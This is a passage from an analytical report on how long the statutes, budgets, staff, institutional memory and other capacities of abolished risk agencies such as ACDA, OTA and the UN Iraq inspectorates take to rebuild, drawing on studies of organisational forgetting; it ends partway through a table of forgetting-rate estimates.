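# Which capacities of an abolished risk agency take longest to rebuild

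## Three abolished agencies and the capacities they held

A risk agency is a public body whose main job is to understand, reduce or verify one class of danger, such as nuclear weapons. Verification means checking, by inspection, monitoring or analysis, that a party is doing what it agreed or was ordered to do. Governments tend to create risk agencies when a danger is prominent, and sometimes abolish them later. An agency is abolished when it stops existing as a separate body, even if others continue its work.

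A government that decides to restore an abolished agency can pass a law and vote money fairly quickly, but it is much less clear how long the agency will need to regain experienced staff, the trust of foreign officials or its place among the bodies that are routinely consulted. The answer matters to governments that have recently set up bodies to test AI systems for danger. The best-documented cases are older: the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served the US Congress, and the two United Nations inspectorates for Iraq, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC.

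### The agencies

President John F. Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (1998), the agency did research, prepared and managed American participation in arms control negotiations, informed the public and handled the American side of verification. It also published reference works, including the annual *World Military Expenditures*, which the U.S. Government Manual (1998) lists. Its director was the principal adviser on arms control to the president, the secretary of state and the National Security Council. Thomas Graham, a long-time ACDA official, told a Senate subcommittee that this work was kept outside the State Department because the department exists to foster good relations with other countries, and accusing Russia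 of breaking a treaty does not do that (Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). ACDA was always small. In 1998 it had about 250 employees, fewer than some years before, and $41.5 million for the coming fiscal year. By then the Clinton administration had agreed to abolish it as part of a bargain to get a chemical weapons treaty through the Senate, and the State Department took over its functions on 1 April 1999.

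Congress created OTA in 1972 to give it early warning of what new technologies might do, after lawmakers in the 1960s complained that they had to judge large technical programmes on the word of the people proposing them. OTA fits the definition of a risk agency only loosely, since it studied benefits as well as harms and covered energy, health, defence and the environment. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, counts about 750 assessments, papers and other products over two decades. Congress capped the staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985, and the office relied heavily on outside contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Congress then ended its funding as part of a wider drive to shrink government. It left $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and the funding ran out in February 1996.

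UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, was set up after the 1991 Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find the chemical, biological and missile programmes, ensure they were destroyed and watch for any revival, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM worked from New York, Bahrain and Baghdad. The UN's own account of the commission puts its running costs at $25–30 million a year and the value of the aircraft, equipment and experts that governments lent at about twice that, so the full cost was probably nearer $75–90 million a year. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its inspection teams. According to the Washington Institute, an American think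 tank, UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq around the time of the December 1998 bombing, and Iraq refused to let it return.

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. UNMOVIC took over the old mandate, but its staff were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had relied mainly on people whom governments lent and paid (UNMOVIC, 2002). Iraq's oil exports funded the work, with 0.8 per cent of the revenue going to weapons inspection, according to ReliefWeb. Inspections resumed only in November 2002. Three months later UNMOVIC had 75 professional staff at headquarters and 202 people in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, and about a dozen countries had supplied intelligence, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.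 For the next four years the commission went on writing reports "without any substantial functions", according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). Council members could not agree on how to close it. They eventually ended its mandate on 29 June 2007, and the office shut on 29 February 2008.

### Four ways to abolish an agency

How an agency ends matters a good deal, because it settles what a later government has to start from.

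Repeal removes the law that an agency is based on. Its records and former employees still exist, but restarting it requires a new law. None of the cases is a pure repeal. ACDA comes closest; the provision abolishing it in the U.S. Code's *Abolition of United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* is a single sentence. But the agency's legal duties continued, because the next provision transfers every function of the agency and its director to the secretary of state, and a later one treats nearly every mention of the director in older laws, regulations and agreements as a mention of the secretary.

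ACDA is mainly a case of absorption, in which staff and functions pass to a larger department. Of the four forms, absorption keeps the most staff. Dean Rust, who had spent some 25 years at ACDA and helped to plan the merger, recalled in an oral history published by ADST that about 200 people moved and "no one lost their job". ACDA did lose its separate organisation with its own head, and Graham thinks this is the hard part to reverse. A merger leaves no such structure to restaff. When the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 per cent in 1973, the structure survived, so a new director, Fred Iklé, was able to restore the agency within a few years.

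Defunding, by contrast, removes an agency's staff but leaves its legal powers in place. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Legally, OTA can still demand information from any executive department, and its bipartisan board of House and Senate members can issue subpoenas. But the board lapsed in the mid-1990s, and only the board can appoint a director. Congress could restart OTA with an appropriation and a set of appointments. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final law did not include the money. Any new funding would go to an office with no director, staff or work in progress.

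UNMOVIC ended when the Security Council, which had ordered its work, voted to terminate its mandate, with 14 in favour, none against and Russia abstaining. It left behind an archive, with the confidential parts closed for 30 or 60 years, and several hundred trained people who had gone back to other jobs. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007), encouraged member states "to maintain similar expertise for the future" but did not require them to. A year later the secretary-general was still suggesting that the world might benefit from a practical way to preserve that expertise. Ewen Buchanan, a former UNMOVIC spokesman, told Herald Scotland that it had "largely been lost".

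### Eight capacities and the time to rebuild them

An agency is a bundle of different things, and they need not return at the same speed. Eight of them are worth comparing.

| Capacity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal authority to exist and to act | The 1972 act behind OTA, which Congress never repealed |
| Budget | Money to run the body from year to year | ACDA's $41.5 million for fiscal 1999 |
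| Offices | Premises, equipment and administrative support | UNSCOM's bases in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad |
| Institutional memory | What an organisation knows from its past and can use, held in people, records and routines | What UNSCOM veterans could teach UNMOVIC's recruits |
| Cleared specialists | Technical experts whom the government has vetted for access to secret information | ACDA's verification staff |
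| Counterparts | Officials or bodies in other governments or organisations with whom the agency regularly deals | The dozen or so countries that gave UNMOVIC intelligence |
| Data series | Measurements of the same thing, by the same method, at regular intervals | ACDA's *World Military Expenditures* |
| Standing seat | A recognised right to be present and heard whenever officials decide on the agency's subject | The ACDA director's role as adviser to the National Security Council |

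Part of institutional memory is tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but have not written down and often could not fully write down, so an archive does not contain it. Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of know-how that an organisation gained by doing its work. It can begin while the agency is still open, if the work stops. A data series matters largely because it supplies a baseline, a record of conditions at a known date against which people can judge later change.

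The eight capacities also overlap. When a specialist resigns, the agency loses some of its institutional memory and perhaps the trust of a foreign colleague who had dealt with that one person for ten years.

Rebuild time runs from a funded decision to restore a capacity until that capacity again does its former job. The years spent waiting for the decision count separately because they depend on politics. For example, in 2020, about a quarter of a century after OTA closed, Congress had still not funded it. Those years don't show how long an office of 143 people takes to rebuild, since the rebuilding never began.

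The rebuilding time of the Iraq inspectorate is harder to measure. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed on 27 November 2002, a gap of nearly four years. The Security Council took the first year to settle on UNMOVIC as the replacement for UNSCOM. UNMOVIC had a source of funding for the other three years and used them to recruit and train staff, but it was also waiting to enter Iraq, so those years include both rebuilding and waiting. ACDA's recovery is easier to date, because the agency was cut in 1973 and had recovered by the middle of the decade. But ACDA was only damaged, and an abolished agency would presumably take longer to rebuild.

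### How far the evidence goes

All three agencies were abolished between 1995 and 2008, two of them were American, and none has a similar surviving agency to compare it with. These cases can show that a capacity was slow to return in a particular place, and often why, but three are too few to give an average rebuilding time.

Much of the testimony also comes from people who worked at the abolished bodies. They know best what the agencies did, but they have obvious reasons to believe it mattered. In the U.S. Senate's *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future* (1994), by contrast, a senator who wanted to close the agency argued that other parts of the executive branch duplicated all its capabilities. The senator listed more than $500 million a year of arms control spending at the State Department, the Department of Energy, the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Joint Staff. If that argument is right, abolition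 destroyed almost no capacity and there is little to rebuild.

The figures show that other departments spent a lot on arms control, but not that they did the same work as ACDA. Rust, who had to combine the two staffs, found "very little overlap" between ACDA and the State Department, though he does not discuss the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service, which had no stake in the merger, expected its effects to be modest.

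Former officials are probably most believable when they concede something. Rust admits that the State Department's regional desks listened to him more after he became their colleague. Michael Krepon writes in *ACDA*, a short history of the agency, that it "never felt independent" when he worked there under President Carter.

The date of abolition can also mislead, because some capacities had decayed long before it. Stephen Ledogar, a former ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva, remembers in the ADST collection that the best people began to leave ACDA once its enemies had won control of the Senate in 1994. By early 1997 all four of its assistant directors had gone, with no prospect of replacement, Graham reports. By April 2000, after more than a year without inspections, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, according to UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for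 the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000).

Comparing ACDA in March 1999 with the State Department's new arms control bureaus a month later would therefore show little change and miss much of the loss. It is fairer to compare a successor with the agency as it was when it last did its job well. For ACDA, that means going back at least to the early 1990s. Krepon places its heyday even earlier, in its first years.

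## Statutes, budgets and offices

Judging by four American bodies, statutes, budgets and offices come back faster than the other five capacities. This is to be expected, because a legislature can supply all three by voting for them. Once a government has decided to pay, an organisation can fill its posts and publish work within roughly two to six years. But that decision can take decades, and an office with a law, money and a full staff may still not do its predecessor's job.

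### What reopening OTA would take

The 1972 act is still in force, so OTA is a good test of how much a surviving statute helps an agency reopen. The Congressional Research Service raises one legal doubt about reopening the office with funding alone, because the law that ended its funding also referred to the "abolition" of OTA. Congress might therefore want to state explicitly that the 1972 act applies again.

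Once the money was available, congressional leaders would have to appoint twelve voting members to the Technology Assessment Board, six from each chamber and split evenly by party. The board would choose a director and ten outside experts for an advisory council, and the director would then hire the analysts. A dispute over the board would delay the other appointments and the hiring. In OTA's final Congress, the House never formally appointed its members, and the senators ran the board without them.

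Offices are a smaller problem. The 1995 law provided for the disposal of everything OTA owned, including its library, so a new office would need rooms, furniture and computers. But the 1972 act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to provide OTA with accounting, personnel and purchasing services. It also lets executive departments lend staff. The old reports survive in an archive at Princeton University and at a policy group that supports revival, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). These collections do not preserve the working knowledge of the people who wrote the reports.

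### The revival bids

The Congressional Research Service found no bills to revive the agency in the Congresses that sat from 1997 to 2000. Since then, members have made at least nine attempts to revive it that specified a funding amount, and one in October 2026 that did not.

| Year | Bid | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill by Rep. Rush Holt | $20 million a year for six years | No action in committee |
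| 2003 | Bill by Holt | $20 million a year for six years | No action in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Sen. Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year for six years | No action in committee |
| 2011 | Amendment by Holt | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2014 | Amendment by Holt | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2016 | Amendment by Rep. Mark Takano | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
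| 2017 | Amendment by Takano | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2019 | House funding bill for the legislative branch | $6 million | House passed it; the final act left it out |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | OTA remained unfunded |
| 2026 | Bill by Takano and four colleagues | None specified | Introduced on 29 October |

The early bids would have restored something close to the old OTA, but the later ones would have paid for only the beginnings of an office. The House approved $6 million in 2019, which was less than a fifth of OTA's fiscal 1995 budget ($33.4 million in 2019 prices) and less than its first appropriation, for fiscal 1974 ($8.6 million in the same prices).

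Open support has shrunk as well. Takano's 2019 bill to rename and update the office had 51 co-sponsors, all but one of them Democrats. The next version had 31 and the one after that 11, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), which favours revival. Co-sponsor counts probably understate support, however. In February 2016 a resolution calling for OTA's return attracted only 14 co-sponsors, but four months later 179 members voted to fund the office.

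The newest bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its sponsors include one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). Congress had about two months left to pass the bill when the sponsors introduced it.

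The sponsors want a new law even though the old one still stands. The Congressional Research Service describes the trade-off. Reopening OTA under the 1972 act would be simple and perhaps quick, but it would bring back all the features that critics disliked. Amending the act could answer the critics, but it would mean hearings, studies and a possible failure to agree. OTA's supporters have tried both routes, and so far having the old law in place has saved them very little time.

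### The case against OTA

The critics had some good points. The most common complaint, from supporters as well as opponents, was that OTA was slow. A full report usually took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders reply that its staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers, and that many of the long reports stayed useful for years.

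The complaint seems fair, but moving the work elsewhere did not necessarily make it faster. The National Academies, the chartered scientific bodies that some lawmakers expected to fill the gap, also took an average of 18 months per study, often after six to nine months spent arranging the contract.

The charge of bias centred on missile defence. In 1984 OTA published a paper that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme, and experts at the programme's office and at Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, and OTA refused.

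Three reviewers commended the paper, but their support carries less weight because OTA's director had picked them and Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage did, however, judge OTA's quality controls to be about as careful as those of its sister agencies. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, finds it unsurprising that one party suspected OTA of bias, because the other had dominated Congress throughout the office's life. An evenly split board was evidently not enough to prevent this suspicion.

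The main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled OTA's budget, said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same studies. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator on OTA's board, disagreed. He pointed out that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, against 4 per cent at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own work, as Duffany recounts. Grassley was probably right about 1995, since GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002. Packard's argument is much stronger now because GAO has grown since then.

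The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. The federation supports reviving OTA, so it has little reason to invent this explanation. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, said the small office got lost in the rush to shrink government. Both accounts could be true, since an office with few regular users has few defenders when cuts come.

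The 1972 act may have contributed to the office's closure, because it lets only committee chairs, the board and the director start a study, which leaves out most members of Congress. Takano's 2019 bill would have let any member request one. If the federation is right about demand, funding the office without amending the act would reopen it with one of the causes of its closure still in place.

### The substitute at GAO

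Congress still wanted technical advice after 1995, and at first it turned to the National Academies. The number of studies it requested from them rose from about 22 in the 1995–96 Congress to 59 in the next, but had returned to the usual level by 2001–02.

GAO became the more lasting substitute, though it started small. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO published the result, a study of biometric technology for border security, in November 2002. For fiscal 2005 GAO asked for $545,000 and four posts to produce one assessment a year. The House turned down a $30 million plan for an assessment centre within GAO. GAO published no assessments between April 2005 and July 2010, and none for almost four years from September 2011. By April 2020 it had produced 16, according to the Congressional Research Service.

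GAO's serious build-up began in January 2019, when it set up an office called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics with encouragement from Congress. The office started with 49 staff and planned to have 70 by the end of that fiscal year, then between 100 and 140 if Congress asked for enough work. Meanwhile, a House committee approved the $6 million for OTA (Behrens, 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*), but only GAO's expansion went ahead.

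GAO's science and technology team grew well past the plan. GAO's chief scientist wrote in The Hill that it had tripled in three years, which implies roughly 150 people, slightly more than the 143 permanent staff Congress had allowed OTA. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) gives a projected staff of 175 for 2025, including 42 with doctorates. GAO therefore took about three years to match OTA's permanent staff, but it started with 49 experienced people and had buildings, a payroll and a reputation, all of which a new office would lack.

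The team's budget is harder to establish because GAO's accounts do not show it separately. Figures in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) imply that GAO as a whole spent about $215,000 on personnel per full-time post in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the team's 175 people would cost roughly $38 million a year, about what OTA cost after adjusting for inflation. Congress is therefore probably already paying for something of OTA's size, although the GAO team spends part of its time auditing federal programmes.

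Output is even easier to misread, because OTA's total of roughly 750 publications includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, while GAO's total of 16 counts only full assessments. GAO's total also comes from years when it had few people for the work. The ratio of almost fifty to one therefore overstates how much more productive OTA was.

From 2019 to February 2025, the GAO team issued 32 assessments, 53 two-page summaries called Spotlights and 67 audit reports, or about 25 publications a year, compared with about 34 a year for OTA. This comparison favors GAO, because a Spotlight takes about three months and an audit of a research agency is not a technology assessment. Comparing only full assessments would be fairer, but OTA's total of 750 publications does not separate them. GAO issued six full assessments in 2024. By April 2026, its list of assessments since 2019 had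 grown to 44, including those still in progress.

Whether GAO now does OTA's former job is disputed. GAO believes its products meet "almost any" scientific or technical need Congress has. Sceptics have argued that an organisation of auditors would offer few policy options and struggle to look far ahead. GAO has partly answered them. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11 policy options, and in November 2024 it began a series on technologies that may matter in the longer term. But it still has nothing like OTA's board, on which equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw each project. Legislators who distrust experts chosen by the other party may care more about such a board than about how many staff have doctorates.

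The team is also less secure than its growth suggests. In 2025 a House funding bill proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 per cent. According to MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that the cut would remove at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of the workforce, and reverse the build-up of scientific expertise. Congress rejected the cut but held the appropriation at $811.9 million for a third year, below the $933.9 million sought in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*. With costs rising, GAO has still had to shrink, from 3,556 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in 2026, and it planned for 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress approved an increase.

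Congress has never given GAO specific legal authority for technology assessment, relying instead on instructions in the reports that accompany funding bills. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from July 2026, would make the technology office a permanent part of GAO. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), also a draft bill, provides for a separate congressional science adviser.

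OTA still has a statute but no staff. GAO's team of about 175 people is clearly more useful to Congress, even though it has no statute of its own. A permanent legal basis would make the team harder to dissolve quietly, but OTA's experience shows that it would not protect the team's funding.

GAO's success has probably made OTA's return less likely. In 2018 Congress commissioned a study of its technical advice from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government should work. The 2019 report did not evaluate reviving OTA because the panel thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the task. Michael McCord, a member of the panel, told lawmakers that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that", and this long gap had become a reason to doubt that a revived office would keep its support.

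### Two bodies that recovered

In 1995 Congress defunded both OTA and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that recommends better procedures to other federal agencies. Only the conference came back. Congress gave it $1.5 million in 2009, the Senate confirmed a new chairman in March 2010, and the conference adopted its first new recommendation that December. Congress took about 14 years to restore its funding, after which rebuilding took less than two years. Its appropriation had reached $3.1 million by fiscal 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) still included it.

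The Congressional Research Service mentions the conference as an example of how OTA could restart with a small sum and grow. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because the conference needs few employees. Most of its members are officials, lawyers and academics who have other jobs and contribute their time. Its first $1.5 million was almost half of what it would receive a decade later, whereas an OTA with $6 million would have much further to grow.

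ACDA's recovery under Fred Iklé was different because the agency never closed. After the 1973 cut it still had 70 per cent of its budget, its founding law, its premises and a director's post that carried access to the president. Iklé could therefore start rebuilding at once, without first persuading Congress to re-create anything.

One case cannot prove that a cut is always better than a closure, and ACDA might have slowly declined under a new director with less skill or support. But because it was never closed, ACDA avoided the long wait for a decision to rebuild, which took up most of the time in the other cases. OTA has been closed for almost 31 years. An analyst who was 40 when it closed is now past 70, so even if Congress funded it again tomorrow, the new director would recruit almost entirely from people who had never worked there.

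### How long OTA took the first time

OTA's early years are perhaps the best guide to what would follow a vote to reopen it. It had 42 staff in fiscal 1974, when it received its first appropriation, and 151 by fiscal 1977. With a law and a growing budget, OTA reached its full size in about three years, much as the GAO team did later.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did not yet have the trust of Congress. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit and Congress had cut the budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Critics had some reason to call OTA partisan in those years, since a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office and board members had their own aides working inside it.

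Repairing OTA's credibility took longer than hiring its staff had. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made a point of keeping OTA out of party disputes. The federation estimates that building OTA's credibility took most of a decade. In 1988, four years after the fight over missile defence, an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player", but Congress closed it seven years later.

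A reopened office could copy the rules that Gibbons and the board developed, which might save several years. Members of Congress would still want to see how the office behaved when a report embarrassed one of the parties, and more funding can't make that happen sooner.

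## Institutional memory

A legislature cannot restore the old staff's knowledge just by funding a new staff. How much of that knowledge a new agency can recover depends on where the old agency kept it, how long ago that agency closed, and whether anyone has used the knowledge since.

### Where an agency keeps its memory

Institutional memory is stored in people, records, routines and shared stories. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, by Corbett, Grube and colleagues, describes a similar list from Christopher Pollitt: staff experience, databases and paper files, the management system, and the norms of the organisation's culture.

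When another agency absorbs an office, most of the office's staff remain within reach. After the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency merged into the State Department, new colleagues there could still find its former staff and ask them questions. When an office closes outright, its staff take whatever jobs they can get.

Records are usually the part of an agency's institutional memory that best survives abolition. Allott (2025) describes a team of policy experts at Britain's Department of Health, some on loan and some on fixed-term contracts. The new government's spending cuts ended the team in 2011, and one member, Kathy Melling, spent her last weeks there archiving its material. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also left archives.

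*Conceptualizing organizational forgetting in a crisis context* (Broekema, 2025) notes that documents last a long time and are easy to pass on but capture little tacit knowledge. To use a document, a reader has to know that it exists, see that it is relevant and find it in time. People can also keep following a protocol long after they have forgotten the reason for it, so they can't tell when it no longer makes sense.

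Routines are more fragile, because they exist only while people perform them. An office's routines include who drafts a paper, who checks it and who expects a phone call before it goes out. A closure ends these routines in a day, while a merger gradually replaces them with the habits of the larger department.

After an agency closes, former staff may keep telling each other their stories, but the agency no longer hires newcomers, so the people who eventually do the job again never hear them.

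Broekema expects lessons to be least likely to be forgotten when one unit learns, stores and applies them, and most likely when they have to be brought in from an outside body that learned them. A rebuilt agency reading its predecessor's files is close to the worst case. This ranking seems plausible, but it is theoretical and not based on measurement.

### Why governments forget

Governments also lose institutional memory without abolishing an agency. Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, studied what became of the lessons from four inquiries, into the 2007 floods in England, the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand, the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, and the SARS outbreak in Ontario, Canada. All four places have parliamentary government on the British model. The study drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public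 sector leaders. ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019) summarises the four causes of memory loss that Stark identified.

Interviewees most often attributed the loss of institutional memory to staff turnover and departmental reorganisation. Another cause was weak absorptive capacity, meaning a limited ability to build lessons into existing laws and procedures. Reforms on floods, bushfires and earthquakes all had to fit into complicated planning rules, and officials were already forgetting some of the reforms. Victoria did better where it had an independent monitor to check that the government kept its commitments.

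Stark also found strategic forgetting. Elections and media pressure push old issues aside, and people in government sometimes encourage this because it suits them. The last cause was a lack of storytelling. Interviewees repeatedly stressed the value of people who could tell newcomers what had happened in each crisis and why the rules had changed afterwards.

Abolition is an extreme form of staff turnover because it removes everyone, including the people who pass on stories of the past. In Stark's comparison of different kinds of organisation, central agencies, which are close to the prime minister or premier, lose their memory fastest because ambitious officials pass through them quickly. Line departments, which run a policy area such as health, lose it a little more slowly, partly because interest groups keep reminding them of the past. Expert agencies keep it best because their specialists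 tend to stay and regard preserving it as part of the job.

Most risk agencies are expert agencies, and absorption moves their staff into a line department. If Stark is right, institutional memory then fades faster even if every employee keeps a job. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from interviews and none of the four governments studied was American. Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026) have since compared the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, and again conclude that officials cannot always recall or use what their organisations once knew.

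Corbett and colleagues think that government memory is "dynamic". It is held by people across many organisations, who combine the records with their own experience to tell stories about the past, and these stories can conflict. They think much of the worry about government memory is based on a mistaken "static" view, in which a department holds a single memory in its files and the task is to store the files properly. The argument draws on 40 interviews about four policies in three countries. One was the introduction of smart electricity meters in Victoria, where people tell a story of failure that an auditor-general's report makes more believable.

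If memory is spread widely, as this view holds, closing an agency does not destroy all of it. OTA's outside contractors and the committee staff who read its reports also held some of its memory. But an archive is much less useful than the static view suggests if nobody is left to interpret it. The rival stories also survive, so a new director of OTA would hear from both its critics and its defenders, with little first-hand knowledge to judge between them.

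Not all forgetting is bad. Stark (2024) argues in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* that too much remembering can discourage officials from retrying something that failed once. Broekema adds that lessons go out of date and that some routines never worked well. OTA's slowness may be an example, since staff who had never learned to work slowly might more easily meet the newest bill's two-week deadline.

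Abolishing an agency ends its good habits along with its bad ones. Closing OTA ended its slow reports, but also John Gibbons's safeguards against partisanship.

### The forgetting model

Economists have tried to measure how fast organisations forget. Their standard model treats know-how as a stock that grows with work and shrinks with time:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of usable experience at the start of month t, and q(t) is the new experience it gains during that month, which economists usually measure by output, such as the number of ships built. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of the stock that lasts from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation loses none of its experience, and if λ is 0.96, it loses 4 per cent every month.

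A closed agency does no more work, so q is zero and the stock after n months is λⁿ times what it was at the start. A loss of 4 per cent a month leaves 61 per cent of the experience after one year and 14 per cent after four years, about as long as inspectors were out of Iraq. A loss of 1 per cent a month leaves 89 per cent after one year and 62 per cent after four. Small differences in λ matter a lot over a gap of a few years but less over a very long one. After the almost 31 years that OTA has been closed, even a loss of 1 per cent a month would leave only about 2 per cent.

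The same equation describes rebuilding. An agency that works at a steady pace eventually reaches a level of experience, q/(1−λ), at which each month's new experience only replaces what it forgets. If the old agency had reached this level, and its successor starts from nothing and works at the same pace, the successor will have 1−λⁿ of the old level after n months. With a monthly loss of 4 per cent, that is 39 per cent after one year and 86 per cent after four. With a monthly loss of 1 per cent, it is only 11 per cent after one year and 38 per cent after four.

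When an agency forgets slowly, more of its knowledge survives the gap between agencies. But slow forgetting also means that the old agency's stock of knowledge included many years of work, so a successor that has to start from nothing will need many years to match it.

### What the estimates show

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this form of the model in 1990, in a study of American shipyards in the Second World War. The yards built many Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, so changes in productivity were fairly easy to see. In the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, as putting the estimated loss of experience at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep 3 to 14 per cent of its experience after a year.

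Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same industry using original documents in the National Archives, which provided the data needed to account for changes in the mix of products. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship can need more hours even if its workers have forgotten nothing. Thompson also tried other shapes for the learning curve and examined labour turnover. The resulting estimates of the rate of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

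Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate of knowledge loss as 3 to 6 per cent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the top of the range. At 3 per cent a month, a yard would still have 69 per cent of its knowledge after a year. If the true rate is zero, the best-known example of organisational forgetting is not a valid one.

The evidence from aircraft is stronger. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The hours fell as Lockheed gained experience, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. The hours then rose again, even though Lockheed had built more planes by that point. Output had fluctuated between 4 and 42 planes a year, and a fall in output usually brings layoffs.

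A model without forgetting fits the first 112 planes well and the later ones badly. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the model's squared errors fell by more than three quarters. In the preferred estimate, 4% of experience is lost each month (λ = 0.96). Benkard thinks union rules help to explain such a high loss. They let senior workers take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs and gave existing staff first claim on vacancies, so one opening could move people through as many as ten positions.

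Benkard also estimates that doubling a firm's experience cuts the labour needed per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Combined with the forgetting rate, this suggests that a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next plane by around 40 per cent, and four years would more than triple it.

Benkard considered other explanations, including a 1977 strike and the difficulty of building two versions at once, and found that forgetting fitted the data better. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who used costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas to test whether workers forget when production slows or whether other disruption explains the costs. They compared costs before and after a strike, when line workers are away but managers stay and fill in for them. The same question would apply to a reopened agency,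 which might be slow in its first year because of missing computers and half-filled teams as well as lost memory.

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) follows individual workers, which the shipyard and aircraft studies could not do. It uses Mississippi records that show which paramedic went on each ambulance run. The study covers about 140,000 trauma cases from 2001 to 2005, and uses records back to 1991 to establish each paramedic's experience. It measures performance by the time from the first alert until the patient reached hospital. Dispatchers send the nearest available crew, so experienced paramedics are unlikely to have simply been given easier patients.

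David and Brachet found that an ambulance company kept about 70 per cent of its experience from one quarter to the next, and therefore only about 25 per cent after a year. Experience lost about 23 per cent of its value each quarter when the people who had it stayed, and about 63 per cent when they left. When a beginner replaces an average paramedic, roughly 62 per cent of the forgetting comes from the departure and 38 per cent from fading skill.

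The staff turnover rate did not measure this loss, because it is the same whether a company replaces its best paramedic or a novice. For the same reason, comparing headcounts before and after a merger is a poor measure of how much institutional memory survived.

The lowest estimate of knowledge depreciation, apart from Thompson's possible zero, comes from office work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. The firm became more efficient with experience and lost "virtually no" knowledge.

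| Work | Estimated loss | Experience left after a year without new work |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
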